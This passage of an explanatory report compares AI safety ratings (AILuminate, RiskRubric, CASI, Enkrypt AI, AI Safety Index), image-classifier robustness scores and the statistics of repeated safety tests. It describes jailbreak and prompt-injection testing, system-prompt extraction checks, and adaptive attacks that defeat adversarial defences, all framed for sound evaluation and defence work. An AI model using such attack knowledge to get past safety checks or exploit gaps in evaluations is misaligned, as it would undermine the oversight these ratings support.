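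AILuminate also doesn't measure over-refusal. MLCommons acknowledges that a system could do well by producing nothing useful, although it thinks such systems are rare.

### The jailbreak benchmark

*Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, a draft benchmark from MLCommons, compares the results of 39 systems with and without jailbreaks. MLCommons calls the difference between the two results the Resilience Gap. Under attack, four systems kept the same grade, 29 dropped one grade and six dropped two.

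The results page shows both grades on one scale, with boundaries at violation rates of 7.7%, 23.1% and 46.3%. The reference rate must be about 15.4%, since the boundaries are 0.5, 1.5 and 3 times that figure. A system can therefore be graded Good even if the judge flags more than a fifth of its responses. Five systems fell from Good to Poor, so their violation rates at least doubled.

A system with a small gap can still be less safe under attack than one with a larger gap. Suppose jailbreaks raise one system's rate from 5% to 15% and another's from 21% to 24%. The first falls from Very Good to Good and the second from Good to Fair. The second has the smaller gap, 3 points instead of 10, but the higher rate under attack. A buyer who expects attacks should look at the rate under attack first. The gap is more useful to a developer who wants to know how much of a model's good behaviour depends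 on nobody attacking it.

No one can yet use these results to choose a model, because MLCommons removes the systems' names while a benchmark is in development.

### RiskRubric

RiskRubric, from the Cloud Security Alliance, gives a score from 0 to 100 and a grade from A to F. It has six sub-scores, called pillars, and some of them don't depend on a model's responses at all. In June 2026 the alliance announced new pillars and weights, which Catteddu (2026), in *RiskRubric Updates*, lists:

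| Pillar | What it covers | Old weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Published data sources, training disclosures, licence terms | 15% | 16% |
| Reliability | How much outputs vary when a test is repeated | 20% | 16% |
| Security | Prompt injection, jailbreaks, running hostile code | 25% | 20% |
| Privacy | Requests for personal data, leaks of training data | 20% | 16% |
| Safety | Filters against harmful content | 15% | 16% |
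| Reputation | The model's history and improvement over time | 5% | 0% |
| Excessive Agency | Whether the system stays within its scope | 0% | 16% |

According to Sima, each model was tested at launch with more than 1,000 reliability prompts and more than 200 attacks. That is a small number of attacks for a rating that gives security the most weight. If 20 of 200 attacks succeed, the measured rate is 10%, but because of chance alone the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 7% to 15%.

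RiskRubric's criteria for failure depend on the test. Reavis (2025) gives three examples in *RiskRubric*. The prompt-injection test records where the model ignored its restrictions or revealed its system prompt. The misinformation test compares the model's statements with trusted references. The test for leaks of personal information labels each output by severity. Reavis says that security teams can read the transcripts to help them decide which extra protection a model needs.

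Catteddu explains that the Reputation pillar mixed up the developer's track record with the model's behaviour. Its replacement, Excessive Agency, reflects the growing use of agents, which can do damage by exceeding their instructions. As well as models, the new version will rate agents and MCP servers, which give models access to tools and data through a standard called the Model Context Protocol.

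The new weights can change a score greatly. This example uses invented sub-scores and assumes that the total is a simple weighted sum, as the percentages suggest.

| Pillar | Sub-score | Points under old weights | Points under new weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 65 | 9.75 | 10.4 |
| Reliability | 90 | 18.0 | 14.4 |
| Security | 85 | 21.25 | 17.0 |
| Privacy | 85 | 17.0 | 13.6 |
| Safety | 70 | 10.5 | 11.2 |
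| Reputation | 90 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Excessive Agency | 40 | 0 | 6.4 |
| Total | | 81 | 73 |

The model's score falls by 8 points although the model has not changed. If a B started at 80, as in the bank example, the model's grade would drop to a C. Most of the loss comes from the new pillar, Excessive Agency, which has a weight of 16% and on which the model scores poorly. The weighted average of the five pillars that both versions share falls only from 80.5 to 79.3. The model would need 90 on Excessive Agency to keep its score of 81.

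A company that approves only models that score at least 75 would have to reconsider this one. Before rejecting it, the company should check whether the low sub-score matters for its use. A model that summarises documents without access to tools has few ways to exceed its scope. Catteddu says the new scoring will be tuned to the type of service, so the weights for a plain model may differ from those in the table.

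The Transparency pillar measures disclosure, which a developer can improve without changing the model. Publishing enough to raise that sub-score from 65 to 100 would add 5.6 points to the total. Disclosure helps buyers, but the higher total would not mean the model had become harder to attack.

Catteddu planned to launch the new platform in the third quarter of 2026. Several companies will run the tests, and a confidence index will show how many of them contributed to each score. One of these companies, Tumeryk, has a trial version of its score, according to SecurityBrief US. Tumeryk's chief executive co-wrote the Cloud Security Alliance's *RiskRubric v2 Concept Paper* (2026).

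Buyers should also check the date of a score. Sima said RiskRubric would refresh its ratings monthly, but the Cloud Security Alliance's *RiskRubric Overview* (2025) says that RiskRubric scores every model daily. A score from before the new version means something different, even if the letter is the same.

### F5's CASI and Agentic Resistance Score

F5 publishes two scores every month, CASI for models and the Agentic Resistance Score for whole systems. Higher is better in both. CASI separates simple attacks from complex ones because, according to F5's *Introducing the CASI Leaderboard* (2025), some models fail when given a plain request and others only under a sophisticated attack.

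In an invented example, two models each face 500 simple attacks and 500 complex ones, and 100 attacks succeed against each model, so both have an attack success rate of 10%. Simple attacks make up 90 of the successes against Model A and 10 of those against Model B. Suppose each successful simple attack adds three penalty points and each successful complex one adds one, and the score is 100 minus the percentage of possible penalty points that the model receives. Model A receives 280 of 2,000 points and scores 86, and Model B receives 120 and scores 94.

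If a simple attack lowered the score by ten points instead of three, the scores would be 83.5 and 96.5, and the gap would grow from 8 points to 13. The size of the gap therefore depends on the weights, which F5's explanation doesn't include.

F5's comparison between a bicycle lock and nuclear launch codes is about how much damage an attack does, but the method F5 describes measures how hard the attack is. A simple request that produces a rude joke could therefore count against a model more than a complex attack that produces instructions for a weapon. F5 doesn't explain how CASI measures impact, so a buyer can't be sure that a high score rules out the most dangerous failures.

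CASI also uses what F5 calls a Defensive Breaking Point, which is the easiest successful attack and the least computing power it requires. This is useful because a real attacker will look for the easiest way in. But it can make a score unstable, because a single new attack that needs less computing power can lower the breaking point, and F5 adds new attacks every month.

The growing attack library doesn't fully explain why Grok 4.3's score jumped between July and August 2026, because adding attacks can lower a model's breaking point but can't raise it. If CASI also averages over many attacks, the score may have risen because Grok resisted most of the new ones. Outsiders can't check this without the formula.

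F5's *How CISOs can measure AI security risk* (2026), a guide for heads of security, reports that Qwen3-2B and Qwen3-4B, two sizes of the same Alibaba model, scored 78 points apart in May 2026. F5 concludes that a company should not swap one model for another in the same family without testing the replacement. That is good advice, but the exact size of the gap is unreliable because a score can move 54 points in a month.

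The Agentic Resistance Score combines three measures:

- how sophisticated an attacker has to be to break into the system
- how long the system withstands an attacker who keeps adapting
- how much a failed attack teaches the attacker, for example about the system's filters.

The first two are close to the attacker's knowledge and budget in a threat model. The third is less common in ratings and can conflict with helpfulness. If the bank's assistant explains exactly why it refused a request, an honest customer can rephrase, but an attacker learns what to avoid. A system with uninformative refusals could get a better score and be more frustrating to use.

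F5's leaderboard also lists a "Cost of Security", which relates a model's running cost to its CASI score. If F5 divides the cost by the score, a model that costs $2 and scores 80 gets the same result as one that costs $0.50 and scores 20. A buyer should set a minimum CASI score before looking at the ratio, because a low price can make a weak model look like good value.

F5 publishes each model's results and what goes into both scores. Neither its announcement nor its guide gives the numerical weights, the formula for combining the parts, or the judge's error rates. A buyer can use the scores to decide which models to test further, but can't recalculate the scores.

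### Enkrypt AI's rating

The security company Enkrypt AI uses a much simpler calculation. In July 2025, its *LLM Safety Leaderboard* rated models from 0 (risky) to 5 (safe). The rating depended on what the company calls a NIST Risk Score, the average attack success rate over five tests: bias, harmful content, toxicity, insecure code, and CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics).

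The score's name is Enkrypt AI's own label for a group of risks that it associates with NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The company chooses the tests and calculates the average itself, and it doesn't claim in its explanation that NIST has approved the result.

Enkrypt AI gives three points on the scale. A risk score of 0 earns a 5, a score of 25 earns a 3, and a score of 62.5 earns a 0. All three lie on a straight line:

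rating = 5 − 0.08 × risk score.

Each rating point therefore corresponds to 12.5 percentage points of average attack success. An average above 62.5% would produce a negative rating, so the company presumably sets the minimum rating at zero. The formula may have changed since July 2025.

Because the risk score is a plain average, a complete failure on one test lowers the rating by at most 1.6 points. A model that failed every CBRN attack and no others would have a risk score of 20 and a rating of 3.4, which is better than the 3.0 of a model that failed a quarter of the attacks on each test.

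Enkrypt AI also publishes an OWASP Score, based on a list of the ten main security risks for language-model applications from OWASP, an open project on software security. Enkrypt AI gives the first risk a weight of 10, the second 9, and so on down to 1. For each test, it decides which risks the test relates to and adds up their weights. The bias test relates to prompt injection (10) and data poisoning (7), so it gets 17. The insecure code test gets 18, and the other three tests get 10 each.

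Two invented models show how much the weights matter:

| | Weight | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 17 | 60% | 10% |
| Harmful content | 10 | 10% | 45% |
| Toxicity | 10 | 10% | 20% |
| CBRN | 10 | 10% | 40% |
| Insecure code | 18 | 35% | 10% |
| NIST Risk Score | | 25 | 25 |
| Rating out of 5 | | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| OWASP Score | | 30.0 | 21.5 |

The models have the same rating, but Model D has a lower risk under the OWASP Score even though CBRN attacks succeed against it four times as often. Bias counts for more than CBRN only because Enkrypt AI links it to two items on the list. The order of the list also doesn't show whether the first risk is ten times as serious as the last. A buyer who cares most about dangerous knowledge should use the CBRN result instead of either total.

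The success rates for each test are the most useful part of the leaderboard. As is usual with such ratings, though, Enkrypt AI's explanation of its formulas leaves out the judge and the number of tries the attacker gets, either of which could change the rates.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades companies. For the Summer 2026 edition, the institute collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents, news reports, benchmark results and a questionnaire. Five of the nine companies answered the questionnaire.

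The 37 indicators fall into six domains:

| Domain | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 |
| Current harms | 9 |
| Safety frameworks | 4 |
| Existential safety | 4 |
| Governance and accountability | 4 |
| Information sharing | 10 |

The panel's seven experts gave each company a letter grade in each domain they reviewed, using written standards for each grade rather than ranking the companies against each other. The institute set no weights for the indicators within a domain, so a reviewer could decide that one mattered more than all the others. The institute converted the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ down to 0 for an F, averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, and then averaged the six domain scores.

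Benchmark results have little influence on the overall score. The four benchmark indicators are among the nine in the current harms domain, which counts for a sixth of the overall score. If a reviewer weighted the nine equally, the benchmarks would make up 4/9 of 1/6, or about 7%, of the overall score. A company that went from an F to an A on all four would then gain about 0.3 grade points, roughly the difference between a C and a C+.

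Because every domain has the same weight, an indicator also counts for more if its domain has fewer indicators. If indicators are weighted equally within each domain, each one in existential safety is worth 4.2% of the total and each one in information sharing is worth 1.7%. Reviewers who use their own judgement may depart from these figures, but people outside the panel cannot tell by how much.

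A company's average grade can hide very different results, as a model's average score can. Anthropic has the highest overall grade, a C+, which combines a B+ for information sharing with a D+ for existential safety. Someone who thinks existential safety matters much more than information sharing would give it a lower grade on the same evidence.

Small differences in reviewers' opinions can also change a company's letter grade. OpenAI gets a C with a score of 2.28, and a C+ starts at 2.3 on the usual American scale. If one reviewer had raised OpenAI's grade in one domain by a full letter, its overall score would have risen by at least 0.024, which would probably have been enough for a C+. Google DeepMind also gets a C, with 2.01. The scores are more informative than the letters here, since OpenAI's score is much closer to a C+ than to Google DeepMind's score.

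OpenAI received a C+ in the previous edition. Since then the institute has added indicators on safety incidents and military use, and a new expert has joined the panel. The lower grade may reflect these changes as well as the company's conduct.

The institute acknowledges that, because it relies on public evidence, a company that doesn't publish its good safety practices can look the same as a company with poor ones, and that it can't verify what companies say about themselves. Answering the institute's questionnaire is also one of the 37 indicators, so a company that doesn't respond can lose points both for not answering and for the missing evidence.

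The index publishes its evidence for each company and indicator, so readers can check the facts or reach a different grade from them. But because it keeps the expert reviewers' individual grades confidential, readers can't tell whether the reviewers agreed with each other.

### The five ratings compared

| Rating | What it rates | Test material | Judge | How the results are combined | What outsiders can see |
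|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate | Chat systems | 12,000 hidden prompts on twelve hazards | Secret panel of models | Violation rate divided by a reference rate; fixed limit for the top grade | Hazard definitions, grade formula, some practice prompts |
| RiskRubric, new version | Models, agents and MCP servers | Attacks, repeated prompts and published documents | Automated tests by several companies | Six weighted pillars, tuned to the type of service | Pillars and weights |
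| CASI and Agentic Resistance Score | Models (CASI) and whole systems | Attack library that grows monthly; attack agents | Not specified | Difficulty of attacks and easiest successful attack; three measures for systems | Ingredients and scores, but no weights |
| Enkrypt AI's rating (July 2025) | Models | Attacks in five categories | Not specified | 5 − 0.08 × average attack success rate | Formula and success rates |
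| AI Safety Index, Summer 2026 | Companies | Documents, news reports, questionnaire and benchmark results | Seven experts | Average of reviewers' grades, then of six domains | Evidence and average scores, but no individual grades |

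## Robustness scores for image classifiers

Image classifiers are easier to rate than language models. A classifier assigns each picture to one class from a fixed list, so a rater can compare its answer with the correct label without a judge. Researchers have also largely agreed on one score, robust accuracy, which is the share of images that a model still classifies correctly when an attacker may change each pixel by up to a fixed amount.

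### Robust accuracy

The usual test set is CIFAR-10, which contains 10,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, such as deer and ships. Each pixel consists of three numbers from 0 to 255, and the attacker may raise or lower each number by at most 8. Researchers write this limit as 8/255 because they rescale the numbers to run from 0 to 1. A change this small is hard to see. For *n* images,

robust accuracy = (number of images for which *f*(*x* + *δ*) = *y* for every allowed *δ*) / *n*.

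Here *x* is the image, *y* its correct class, *f* the classifier, and *δ* the attacker's change, which can raise or lower each pixel value by at most 8/255.

An image counts as a failure if even one allowed change leads to a wrong answer. Leaving the image unaltered is also allowed, so robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, the accuracy on unaltered images. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of image classifiers, lists an ordinary model with a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0%.

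Some raters instead report an attack success rate that covers only the images a model classified correctly before the attack. The two measures can rank models differently, as two entries on the leaderboard show:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Correct answers overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large network, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% | 49% |
| Small network, 2020 | 44.73% | 32.64% | 27% |

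The small network has the lower attack success rate, but it gets fewer attacked images right. It had fewer correct answers to lose.

### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

No one can try every allowed change to an image. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced the leaderboard, explains that computing robust accuracy exactly is intractable in general. Raters therefore run an attack and count the images on which it fails. The attack may miss a change that would have worked, so the measured figure is an upper bound on true robust accuracy. Gray Swan's first attacker gave a misleading 0% success rate against Opus 4.5 for the same reason.

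Most attacks on classifiers use the gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the model's error. The attack moves every pixel a little in the direction that increases the error, cuts back any change that exceeds the limit, and repeats. If the gradient is zero or misleading, the attack fails even when harmful changes exist, a problem researchers call gradient masking.

High confidence alone can mask a model's gradients by making them so small that the computer rounds them to zero. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, divided one such model's outputs by a constant, which left all its decisions unchanged but made a previously ineffective standard attack work much better. Another model in their tests had a robust accuracy of 89.48% under one attack and 0% under another.

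### Defences that failed against adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack is designed to defeat a particular defence, based on how that defence works. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that were described as resistant to an attacker with full knowledge of the model. Seven relied on masked gradients, and adaptive attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially. Without any additional protection, the six kept between 0% and 9% accuracy under attack.

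The attacks recovered a usable gradient. Some defences put each image through a step that has no gradient, such as rounding its pixel values. Athalye and his co-authors ran the real step to get the model's answer but replaced it with a smooth approximation when they calculated the gradient. Against defences that changed images at random, they averaged the gradient over many random changes.

One of the two remaining defences was adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked images until it classifies them correctly. It kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the researchers found no sign that it masked gradients.

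The share of developers who tested their own defences with adaptive attacks then rose from almost none in 2017 to nearly all by 2020, according to Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. The researchers still defeated all 13 of the recent defences they examined, using only known techniques. Many developers had reused an attack that beat an earlier defence without adjusting it to their own.

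The result from Tramèr's team shows that "tested with adaptive attacks" is weak evidence of robustness when the developer designed the attacks. It doesn't show that every defence published at the time would fail, because the team chose the 13 defences to illustrate different strategies. The team also concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated, which is a problem for anyone who wants a standard score.

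### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack as a minimum test that anyone can run without adjusting it. It combines four attacks with fixed settings. Two follow the gradients of different measures of the model's error and set their step sizes automatically. A third searches for the smallest change that causes a mistake. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes without using gradients. An image counts as a failure if any of the four attacks succeeds.

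Croce and Hein (2020) ran AutoAttack on 49 models. Robust accuracy was lower than the developers had published for 48 of them, and more than 10 points lower for 13. For the remaining model, AutoAttack's result was within 0.03 points of one from an attack that requires far more computation.

The new figures also changed the ranking. Of the 25 CIFAR-10 models that Croce and Hein tested at 8/255, these four had the highest published scores:

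| Training method | Published | AutoAttack | Published rank | AutoAttack rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation | 68.7% | 36.45% | 1 | 17 |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 66.9% | 26.93% | 2 | 22 |
| Extra unlabelled images | 62.5% | 59.53% | 3 | 1 |
| Feature scattering | 60.6% | 36.64% | 4 | 16 |

Some developers had used only part of the test set, but that could hardly explain drops of 24 to 40 points.

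RobustBench uses AutoAttack as its standard test and also fixes the images, the attacker's limit and the kinds of model it accepts. The limit is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. The leaderboard excludes models whose gradients are generally zero, models that behave randomly, and models that run an optimisation on each image. These features often defeat standard attacks without making a model much more robust. The organisers also run the test themselves.

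Two scores on the same leaderboard therefore estimate almost the same quantity, although seven CIFAR-10 entries use a slightly different limit of about 7.9/255. Each score applies to a trained model rather than to its training method. One method that uses generated images has three entries, which range from 58.50% to 66.10% depending on network size.

A fixed attack may still estimate one model's true robust accuracy more closely than another's, which would make a comparison unfair. RobustBench therefore also lists the lowest robust accuracy that any known attack has achieved and ranks models by that figure. AutoAttack gives a warning if Square Attack, which ignores gradients, lowers the result by more than 0.2 points after the other attacks have run. Such a drop is a sign of gradient masking, because attacks that use gradients should do at least as well as one that doesn't.

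Croce and colleagues introduced the warning because of a defence called k-winners-take-all, which deliberately disrupts gradients. Its developers reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack reduced that to 18.5%, and running Square Attack 30 times reduced it to 7.4%. Tramèr's team measured a robust accuracy of 0.16% on another model with the same defence.

### The leaderboard in 2026

In April 2026, the CIFAR-10 leaderboard for this type of attack listed 98 robust models, none newer than 2024. The top model, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), had a robust accuracy of 73.71%, compared with 59.53% for the best model from 2019.

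The second-placed entry is the same model with an addition called MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in the model's internal signals. Its history shows why the leaderboard needs adaptive attacks:

| Original model | Original, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson and colleagues' model | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| A 2023 model | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |

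MeanSparse seemed to make both models more robust until someone tested them with an attack adapted to it. MeanSparse may not have weakened the models, because the original models' scores are also upper bounds on their robustness, but there is no longer any evidence that it helped. Bunzel (2026) ranks models in *VanillaBench* by AutoAttack alone and so calls the MeanSparse version the most robust.

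For 82 of the 98 models, the AutoAttack score is also the lowest known score. AutoAttack may be accurate for these models, or nobody may have reported a stronger attack.

A paper's AutoAttack score may also come from a shortened version of the test. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out one of the four attacks and uses a quarter of the test images. Its scores are about 0.5 points higher than RobustBench's, a difference almost as large as the gap between first and second place.

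Even an ideal model would probably not reach 100%. Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90% as models and training sets grow. In a small study, they estimated that human accuracy would also level off near that point, because some attacked images no longer match their original labels. Robust accuracy is calculated as if a change of 8/255 never altered the correct answer, which is wrong for those images.

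Robust models also make more mistakes than ordinary models when nobody attacks them. Bunzel found that the 98 robust models had an average clean accuracy of 87.49%, compared with 99.50% for the best ordinary model. The average gap with ordinary models of the same or similar design was 7.6 percentage points.

Whether robustness is worth the loss of accuracy on normal images depends on how common attacks are. Suppose a company must choose between the top robust model, with 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy, and an ordinary model that gets 99.5% of normal images right and every attacked image wrong. If all mistakes are equally serious, the robust model is the better choice only if attackers alter more than about 7% of the images.

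### Certified accuracy

Certified accuracy is the share of images for which a mathematical proof shows that no allowed change can cause a wrong answer. A typical method calculates limits on the model's outputs over all allowed changes. If these limits show that the correct class always scores highest, the image is certified. If they are too loose to show this, the image doesn't count, although the model may be robust on it. Certified accuracy is therefore a lower bound on robust accuracy, and no future attack using only the allowed changes can reduce it.

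A proof and an attack together can narrow the true robust accuracy to a small range. The small network in the first table has a certified accuracy of 32.24% and scores 32.64% under attack, so its true robust accuracy lies between the two. Croce and Hein report a certified accuracy of 93.32% and an accuracy of 93.96% under attack for handwritten digits, at the larger limit that is usual for that task.

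The CIFAR-10 network's developers trained it to make its robustness easy to prove, but it misclassifies more than half of all unaltered images. For models trained in other ways, the certified lower bound is often far below the true robust accuracy. A low certified accuracy may mean that a model is weak or only that the proof method doesn't suit it, so certified accuracy is a poor basis for comparing models trained differently.

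### CLEVER

*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) introduced CLEVER, a score that doesn't depend on any particular attack. For each image, CLEVER measures how steeply the model's outputs can change near that image and uses this to estimate a distance within which no change to the image can alter the model's answer.

Suppose the correct class leads another class by 2 points, and changing the image can shrink that lead by at most 10 points per unit of change. Closing the gap then takes a change of at least 2/10, or 0.2 units. This maximum rate, the steepest slope near the image, is difficult to find. CLEVER estimates it by measuring the slope at a sample of points around the image and applying extreme value theory, the statistics of maximum values. If the estimate is 10 but the steepest slope is really 40, the guaranteed distance is 0.05 units, not 0.2.

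Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". He showed that gradient masking, which makes attacks fail, also makes CLEVER overestimate the change needed to fool a model. CLEVER's developers responded in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), which combines the score with the smooth approximation that Athalye and his co-authors had used, so that CLEVER can assess models that alter their input in a step without a gradient. This handles one cause of masking, but the score is still an estimate from a sample and gives no guarantee.

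### Mean corruption error

Images can also change without an attacker, for example through blur, noise or bad weather. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C to test how well classifiers handle such changes. The benchmark applies 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet photographs, each at five levels of severity. It does not search for the worst change to each image, so the score measures average performance and is weak evidence of resistance to attack.

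An earlier version of the paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), gives the formula. For each kind of corruption,

corruption error = sum of the model's error rates at the five severities / sum of AlexNet's error rates at the same severities.

The mean corruption error is the average over the 15 kinds of corruption, and lower is better. The reference model is AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier. Unlike AILuminate's reference, it stays the same when someone releases a better model.

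Dividing by AlexNet's errors gives more weight to the corruptions that AlexNet handles well. This invented example uses two kinds of corruption:

| | Noise | Blur | Average error | Mean corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 90% | 60% | 75% | 100% |
| Model E | 45% | 45% | 45% | 62.5% |
| Model F | 54% | 36% | 45% | 60% |

Models E and F make the same number of errors, but F has the better score because it does well on blur, where AlexNet makes fewer errors. RobustBench also has leaderboards for corrupted images, but it reports plain average accuracy, so the two models would tie there.

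A low mean corruption error may just reflect high accuracy on all images. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore proposed a relative version, which subtracts the error rate on clean images before dividing. They found almost no improvement by that measure from AlexNet to ResNet, a later family of more accurate classifiers.

Scores from different papers may not match even when the papers use the same formula and reference model. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) notes that researchers have used slightly different procedures for ImageNet-C, and names the source of its own AlexNet figures and image data. A rater who publishes a mean corruption error should also name the source of both.

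### What ISO/IEC 24029 standardises

The ISO/IEC 24029 series, from two international standards bodies, covers how to assess the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 (ISO/IEC, 2021) is a technical report on existing methods. Part 2 (ISO/IEC, 2023) is a full standard on how to select, apply and manage formal methods, which, like certification, prove robustness properties. Part 3, which will cover statistical methods, was a draft in December 2025, and by June 2026 ISO listed the vote on that draft as closed.

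According to their published summaries, Parts 2 and 3 deal with methodology. The summaries don't mention a common score, attack or pass mark. Two suppliers could therefore follow the series and still publish figures that a buyer can't compare, so the buyer should ask which method, images and limit each used.

### Why language models are harder to rate

Raters of language models have no equivalent of the 8/255 limit on how much an attacker may change each pixel. A small change to a photograph's pixels almost always leaves the correct answer the same, but adding the word "not" to a sentence can reverse its meaning. A jailbreak may surround a request with pages of new text and still ask for the same thing. Without an agreed way to measure the distance between two texts, raters have to limit the attacker in other ways, such as by the number of tries, and they choose different limits. They also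 have no exact test of failure, so they rely on judges that sometimes make mistakes.

RobustBench's rules would also exclude many chat assistants, which choose their words partly at random. Its attacks need full access to the model, which many developers don't give outsiders. A standard set of attacks on language models would therefore be further from the worst case than AutoAttack is. In 2025, researchers found that adaptive attacks could defeat many language-model defences that had seemed strong in their developers' own tests.

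## Testing whether a rating repeats

When a model's score changes from one month to the next, as Grok 4.3's CASI score did in summer 2026, the cause may be chance or a change in the model, the attacks or the judge. To tell these apart, a rater can first repeat the whole test with the same system, settings, prompts, attacks and judge, which shows how much the score moves when nothing has changed. The rater can then change one of these at a time and measure the effect. The published rating should give the spread of results as well as the score.

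### How far chance can move a score

Even a frozen test covers only some of the prompts an attacker might use, and a different selection would give a different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the prompts as a random sample from a much larger pool. If a share *p* of *n* prompts leads to failures, the typical size of the chance error is

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

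The usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 standard errors either way. For a failure rate of 10% on 200 prompts, the standard error is 2.1 percentage points and the margin is about ±4 points.

The margin of error is wider when comparing two models, because both measured rates contain chance errors. If the rater tested the models on separate prompts, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. With 200 prompts each, the margin is about ±6 points, so two equally safe models could have measured rates of 10% and 15%.

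| Prompts per model | Margin for one rate of 10% | Margin for a difference | Smallest difference reliably detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | ±4.2 points | ±5.9 points | 8.4 points |
| 1,000 | ±1.9 points | ±2.6 points | 3.8 points |
| 12,000 | ±0.5 points | ±0.8 points | 1.1 points |

The last column gives the smallest real difference that a test would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. This measure follows *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026). A rater who reports "no change" should also publish this figure, because the test could easily have missed a smaller change.

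Testing both models on the same prompts narrows the margin of error. Suppose Model A fails on 20 of 200 prompts and Model B on 32, a difference of 6 points. If each model had faced separate prompts, the margin would be ±6.6 points, so the difference could be chance. If they had faced the same prompts and both failed on 16 of them, A alone would have failed on 4 and B alone on 16. The prompts that were hard for both models would no longer add to the uncertainty, and the margin would shrink to ±4.3 points, which is enough to conclude that A is safer on prompts of this kind. Miller recommends this paired comparison wherever possible, but it requires both models' results on each prompt, which most raters don't publish.

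The formula doesn't work when a test finds no failures, because it gives a margin of zero. If a system's true failure rate were 1.5%, 200 prompts would still produce no failures about 5% of the time (0.985^200 is 0.05). Finding no failures in 200 prompts is therefore consistent with a true rate of up to about 1.5%. As a rule of thumb, this upper limit is 3 divided by the number of prompts.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) show in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that a model can pass a safety test once and fail when the test is repeated. They sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B once each, and none of their three judges found a failure. They then sent each request 100 times with the same wording and settings. A judge based on the Qwen3 model found at least one harmful answer to half of the requests, and one of the researchers, reading the answers informally, put the figure at about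 42%. If every request were equally hard, a failure rate of only 0.7% per response would produce the judge's result.

Small counts also make strict thresholds unreliable. AILuminate allows at most 12 flagged responses out of 12,000 for its top grade, but that count is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.05% to 0.17%. If each test used a fresh set of prompts, a system with a true rate of exactly 0.1% would get the top grade in about 58% of tests, and a system with a true rate of 0.125% would get it in about a quarter.

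### Related prompts

These calculations assume that the prompts are independent, but raters often write several versions of one idea. A model that fails on one wording will probably fail on others, so the extra wordings add less information than their number suggests. If each group contains *m* related prompts, and *r* is the correlation between results within a group, the margin grows by a factor of

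√(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*).

If the 200 prompts are really 20 scenarios in ten wordings each, and results for the same scenario have a correlation of 0.3, the margin for a 10% failure rate almost doubles, from ±4 to ±8 points. If the model treats all ten wordings of each scenario alike, the test is only as informative as 20 prompts. The margin is then ±13 points, and a test with no failures is consistent with a true failure rate of up to 14%.

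Miller found effects of this size in real tests. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the standard error tripled once he allowed for the grouping of questions by passage. On a test of 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, it nearly doubled when he allowed for the grouping by problem. Kaplan writes six wordings of each question but avoids the problem by counting only the questions, not the wordings, when calculating margins.

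### Running the same test twice

The margins above apply to new prompts. A second run on the same prompts should give a result closer to the first. Suppose 15 of the 200 prompts always cause a failure, 10 cause one half the time, and the rest never do. The average score is 10%, and reruns will nearly always land between 8.5% and 11.5%. A rater who published only that spread would make the rating look more precise than it is, because a new set of prompts could move it by 4 points.

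Even so, *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for these statistics, warns that two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. Most of this variation comes from language models choosing their words at random. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) measured how often this randomness changes whether a model refuses. He sent 876 harmful prompts to four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every prompt 20 times, once for each combination of four temperatures and five random seeds (the starting points for the random choices). A judge labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

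Between 18% and 28% of the prompts got more than one label, depending on the model. The table shows how many got more than one label across the five seeds at a fixed temperature.

| Model | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% |

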